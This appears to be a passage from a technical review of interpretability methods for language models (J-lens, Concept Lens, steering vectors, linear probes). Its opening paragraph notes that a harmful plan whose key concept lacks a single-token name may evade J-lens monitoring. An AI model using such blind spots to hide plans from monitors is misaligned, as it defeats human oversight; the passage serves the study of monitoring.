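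Gurnee and colleagues discuss the reverse problem, in which a concept has no single-token name and the J-lens can't identify it directly. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. They expect this limit to explain some of the cases where replacing one J-lens direction with another failed to change the model's answer. They also warn that a harmful plan may not show up clearly if its key concept has no single-token name, and they do not consider J-lens monitoring sufficient by itself.

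Both problems arise because the lens has exactly one direction for each token, so better estimates of $J_\ell$ would not remove either. The J-lens may also be less useful for small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

### Reading concepts that need several tokens

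*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to whole phrases. One of its prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first infer "black hole". The J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, and that token could just as well be the start of "black coffee".

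In the first stage of their method, Concept Lens, the model completes promising tokens such as "black" into candidate phrases, guided by the original prompt. In the second, it reads each candidate in a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." The hidden states over this unrelated sentence carry traces of the candidate. Gong and colleagues subtract the average hidden state at each position, combine the remainders into one vector, and compare its effect under the J-lens with that of the hidden state they want to read.

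One test of whether the vectors reflect more than the first token used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. Each concept had a prompt that implied it without naming it, and a method separated a pair only if it favoured the right concept on both prompts. The first token's direction necessarily separated 0 of the 37 pairs, because it is identical for both concepts. Concept Lens separated between 19 and 26 pairs, depending on the model, compared with about 9 expected from guessing.

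A simpler method averages the directions of all the tokens in a phrase. It cannot distinguish "black hole" from "hole black", but it separated 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for Concept Lens. Concept Lens had a much larger advantage in Gemma-3-12B (26 pairs to 7) and Qwen3-14B (19 to 7). So Concept Lens's vectors contain information from the rest of the phrase, though averaging did nearly as well in Llama.

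The larger weakness is that the method often fails to find the right candidate. In a test with 2,400 prompts, the intended concept reached the top ten at some layer in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. When Gong and colleagues added the concept to the list of candidates, the range rose to 80–99%. A monitor based on this method would therefore miss many concepts because they would not be among its candidates.

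Concept Lens handles tokens that begin several phrases, the problem that "est" and "estuary" posed for output vectors. It doesn't by itself handle words that have several senses. If the candidate is "king", the fixed text doesn't show whether it means a monarch or a card, so the method produces one vector for both. But it also accepts longer candidates, so one could compare "king of England" with "king of hearts" for the same hidden state. Gong and colleagues did something similar with a phrase that was sincere in one conversation and sarcastic in another. The concept "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic context and 4,930th in the sincere one. This is only one example, but it suggests that naming the sense in a phrase could work.

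Another option is the template lens, which Gong and colleagues used for comparison. It builds a phrase's direction from the hidden states of 200 text openings that the phrase would naturally complete. For "king", one could sort the openings into texts about monarchs, cards and chess, and build a direction from each group. Like other directions built from contexts, these would depend on how well the groups match in everything except the sense of "king".

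### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector that makes "queen" more likely than "king" may represent something other than the change from male to female. At the last layer, adding a vector $v$ changes the log-odds of the two tokens by $v\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. In LLaMA-2, $v$ can therefore vary in 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions without changing its effect on this pair. A vector for female words, one for words beginning with "q" and one for lower playing cards could all make "queen" more likely than "king".

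Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors remain undetermined even when one observes the model's whole output. Suppose that one adds $\alpha v$ to a hidden state in a middle layer. For small $\alpha$, the vector of all the logits changes by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits. If $Jv_0=0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

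$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. Since $v_0$ can have any length, there are infinitely many such vectors.

The algebra is correct, but $J$ changes with the prompt. For two vectors to be equivalent in general, $v_0$ must have no effect on any prompt, which is a much stronger requirement than having no effect on one. The argument also fails at the last layer in the framework of Park and colleagues, where $v_0$ would have to leave the log-odds of every pair of tokens unchanged. The differences among 32,000 output vectors almost certainly span all 4,096 dimensions, so only the zero vector would qualify. A last-layer steering vector is therefore fully determined by its effects on the whole vocabulary, though its effect on one pair reveals very little about it.

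Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, at the middle layer of two models. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the resulting text. The average difference from the original vector's results was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, which they count as negligible. A random vector would probably have little effect on formality anyway, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. The result shows that steering tolerates random errors, but it is weak evidence that some directions have no effect at all.

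Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors built in two ways, one from the average difference between contrasting prompts and the other from the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the trait differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations, and by less than 0.2 in eight of ten cases. The paper describes the pair at −0.54 as nearly opposite, but the angle between them is 123 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to opposite.

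Two vectors can also give similar scores because neither has much effect, so this kind of comparison is convincing only when both clearly change the trait relative to unsteered text. When both do, we cannot tell from successful steering which of two quite different vectors represents the trait.

This problem is separate from polysemy and in a way its reverse, because several vectors have the same effect. With "king" and "queen", a researcher can calculate the one vector exactly but doesn't know which of several contrasts it expresses. Finding a unique steering vector would not answer that question.

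### Why steering one concept disturbs others

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains a different failure, in which a vector works on one text but not on another. It keeps the idea that each concept has a fixed direction but allows the directions of independent concepts to overlap. For a particular text, the change from its current representation to one that expresses the target concept defines the central axis of the cylinder. This change is a sum of contributions from several concepts. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel out.

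A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose that the change a text needs is $(1,0)$, made up of $(0.6,0.5)$ from the target concept and $(0.4,-0.5)$ from formality. A real steering vector is an average over many texts, so it won't match this axis exactly. Compare two vectors that miss it by the same angle, about 21 degrees:

$$\begin{aligned}
(0.8,\,0.3) &= 1.04\,(0.6,0.5)+0.44\,(0.4,-0.5),\\
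(0.8,\,-0.3) &= 0.56\,(0.6,0.5)+1.16\,(0.4,-0.5).
\end{aligned}$$

The vector in the first line mostly changes the target concept, and the vector in the second line mostly changes formality. The paper calls the favourable side a sensitive sector. For another text, the same overall change could be the sum of $(0.6,-0.5)$ from the target and $(0.4,0.5)$ from formality, which would make the second vector the better one. The overall change therefore doesn't show which side is favourable. According to the hypothesis, we can estimate how far a steering vector strays from the axis, but not whether straying in that direction helps or hurts.

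The contributions cancel by definition because they must add up to the axis, so the cancellation isn't evidence about language models. The testable part is whether the side a vector falls on affects steering. The paper reports the predicted structure in experiments on 100 concepts and several models.

Overlapping directions are easy to confuse with an ambiguous pair, because in both cases steering towards female words might also change something else. The table shows how the two problems differ.

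| Problem | If every word had one sense | If all concept directions were at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| One token pair expresses several contrasts | Differences in spelling and frequency would remain | Would remain |
| Different vectors have the same effect | Would remain | Would remain |
| Steering one concept changes another because their directions overlap | Would remain | Would disappear |

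Even if sex and card rank had perpendicular directions, steering with "queen" minus "king" would change both, because the vector contains both. Better word lists or contexts could correct this mixing, but not an overlap between the true directions.

### What probes gain and what they absorb

A linear probe has advantages over "queen" minus "king". It learns from labeled hidden states, so a person can label "king" by its meaning in each text, marking texts about monarchs as male or female and leaving out texts about cards. A probe can also combine many ways of expressing the same concept, including names and pronouns, and it needs no pair of tokens.

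The price is that a probe can absorb correlated concepts. Suppose that most of the queens in the texts are modern and most of the kings are medieval. Let sex and era both take the values $\pm1$, with correlation $\rho$, and suppose that the hidden state contains each in a separate coordinate with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The linear probe with the smallest squared error then gives the era a weight of

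$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

relative to its weight for sex. If one uses the difference between the average hidden states for the two sexes instead, as many steering methods do, the relative weight is simply $\rho$.

| Correlation between sex and era | Difference of averages | Probe, noise variance 0.1 | Probe, noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
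| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe picks up less information about era than a difference of averages does, especially if the hidden state represents sex clearly. If the representation is noisy, or if sex and era are strongly correlated, the probe still picks up much of it. The best remedy is to balance the texts so that the queens in them are no more modern than the kings.

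Control tasks, a common check on probes, do not detect this. As Lee and colleagues describe them, these tasks test whether a probe could have learned its labels without help from the model's representation. The probe would pass because the era is in the representation and predicts the label.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how its labels are defined. In an experiment discussed by Lee and colleagues, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained probes on the hidden states of a small model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. The model had a clear linear representation of the board, but not in the terms a person would probably try first. Probes for "male" and "female" could likewise do poorly if a model represents a ruler's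 sex in some other form, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and observing the output, which raises the same problems of interpretation as steering.

### From the last layer to the middle layers

The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last hidden state, where a dot product with the output vectors gives the logits, so the log-odds are exactly linear. Most methods for reading and steering models use earlier layers, and the studies that Lee and colleagues review usually find that probes and steering work best there. In one 28-layer model, for example, both were most effective at layer 15 for traits including truthfulness and sycophancy. Researchers have found non-linear representations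 most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

A short calculation shows what changes in the middle. Let $J(x)$ be the derivative of the last hidden state with respect to the hidden state at an earlier layer. Adding a small vector $v$ at that layer changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by about

$$v\cdot J(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

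The direction that matters depends on the context at earlier layers, but not at the last layer, where $J(x)$ is the identity matrix. The middle layers are therefore not guaranteed to have a male-to-female direction of the kind Park and colleagues define, but they may have different directions for "queen" the monarch and "queen" the chess piece.

Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average over this variation in the J-lens, to separate a general tendency to mention something from its use in one prompt. For a word with several senses, the average may mix directions that the model keeps apart. One could test this by computing $J_\ell$ separately from texts about monarchs, card games and chess, and comparing the three directions for "queen" minus "king". This should take fairly little compute, since the J-lens requires no training.

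Lee and colleagues suggest that the different versions of the linear representation hypothesis can be linked at any layer. If we measure a feature by the dot product $h\cdot v$, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ raises the measurement by $\alpha\|v\|^2$. This is true of any vector, even a random one, because it follows from the definition of the measurement. It doesn't show that the model's output will change as intended, so it can't replace the last-layer theorems.

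### Stating a claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about a linear representation should name the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. Otherwise, two studies can use the same word for different things. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender as the change from masculine nouns to feminine ones, while a study of Claude 3 Sonnet looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

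Formally, let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at the chosen location for an input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x)+b,\ f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable average error. This covers only whether the information is there. A claim that the model uses the information also has to specify an intervention on the hidden state and the change in the output that should follow.

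For "queen" minus "king", one can now write down two separate claims about the same vector:

| Part of the claim | Sex | Card rank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 7B |
| Location | Last hidden state | Last hidden state |
| Feature | Sex of the ruler whom the next word names | Whether the next card is a king or a queen |
| Dataset | Texts about monarchs that make the ruler's sex clear | Texts about card games that make the next card clear |

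Both claims could be true with an error of, say, at most 5%, so the vector no longer needs a single correct name. The definition also requires a value of $f(x)$ for every input in the dataset, so a researcher who wants to include chess commentaries in a claim about sex has to decide how to label them. The one-concept-per-token assumption makes this decision easy to miss because it gives every "king" the value male.

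The definition only requires that some $W$ exists, so a probe pointing in a quite different direction could make a claim about "queen" minus "king" true. To rule this out, it seems necessary to fix $W$ to that vector and learn only the threshold $b$.

Second, the dataset must include cases where the possible readings give different answers, as in the tests for shared confounds. If every text leads to "king" or "queen", a direction for sex can't be distinguished from a direction for first letters. Adding texts that lead to "lord" or "lady" helps because only a direction for sex should still give the right answer there.
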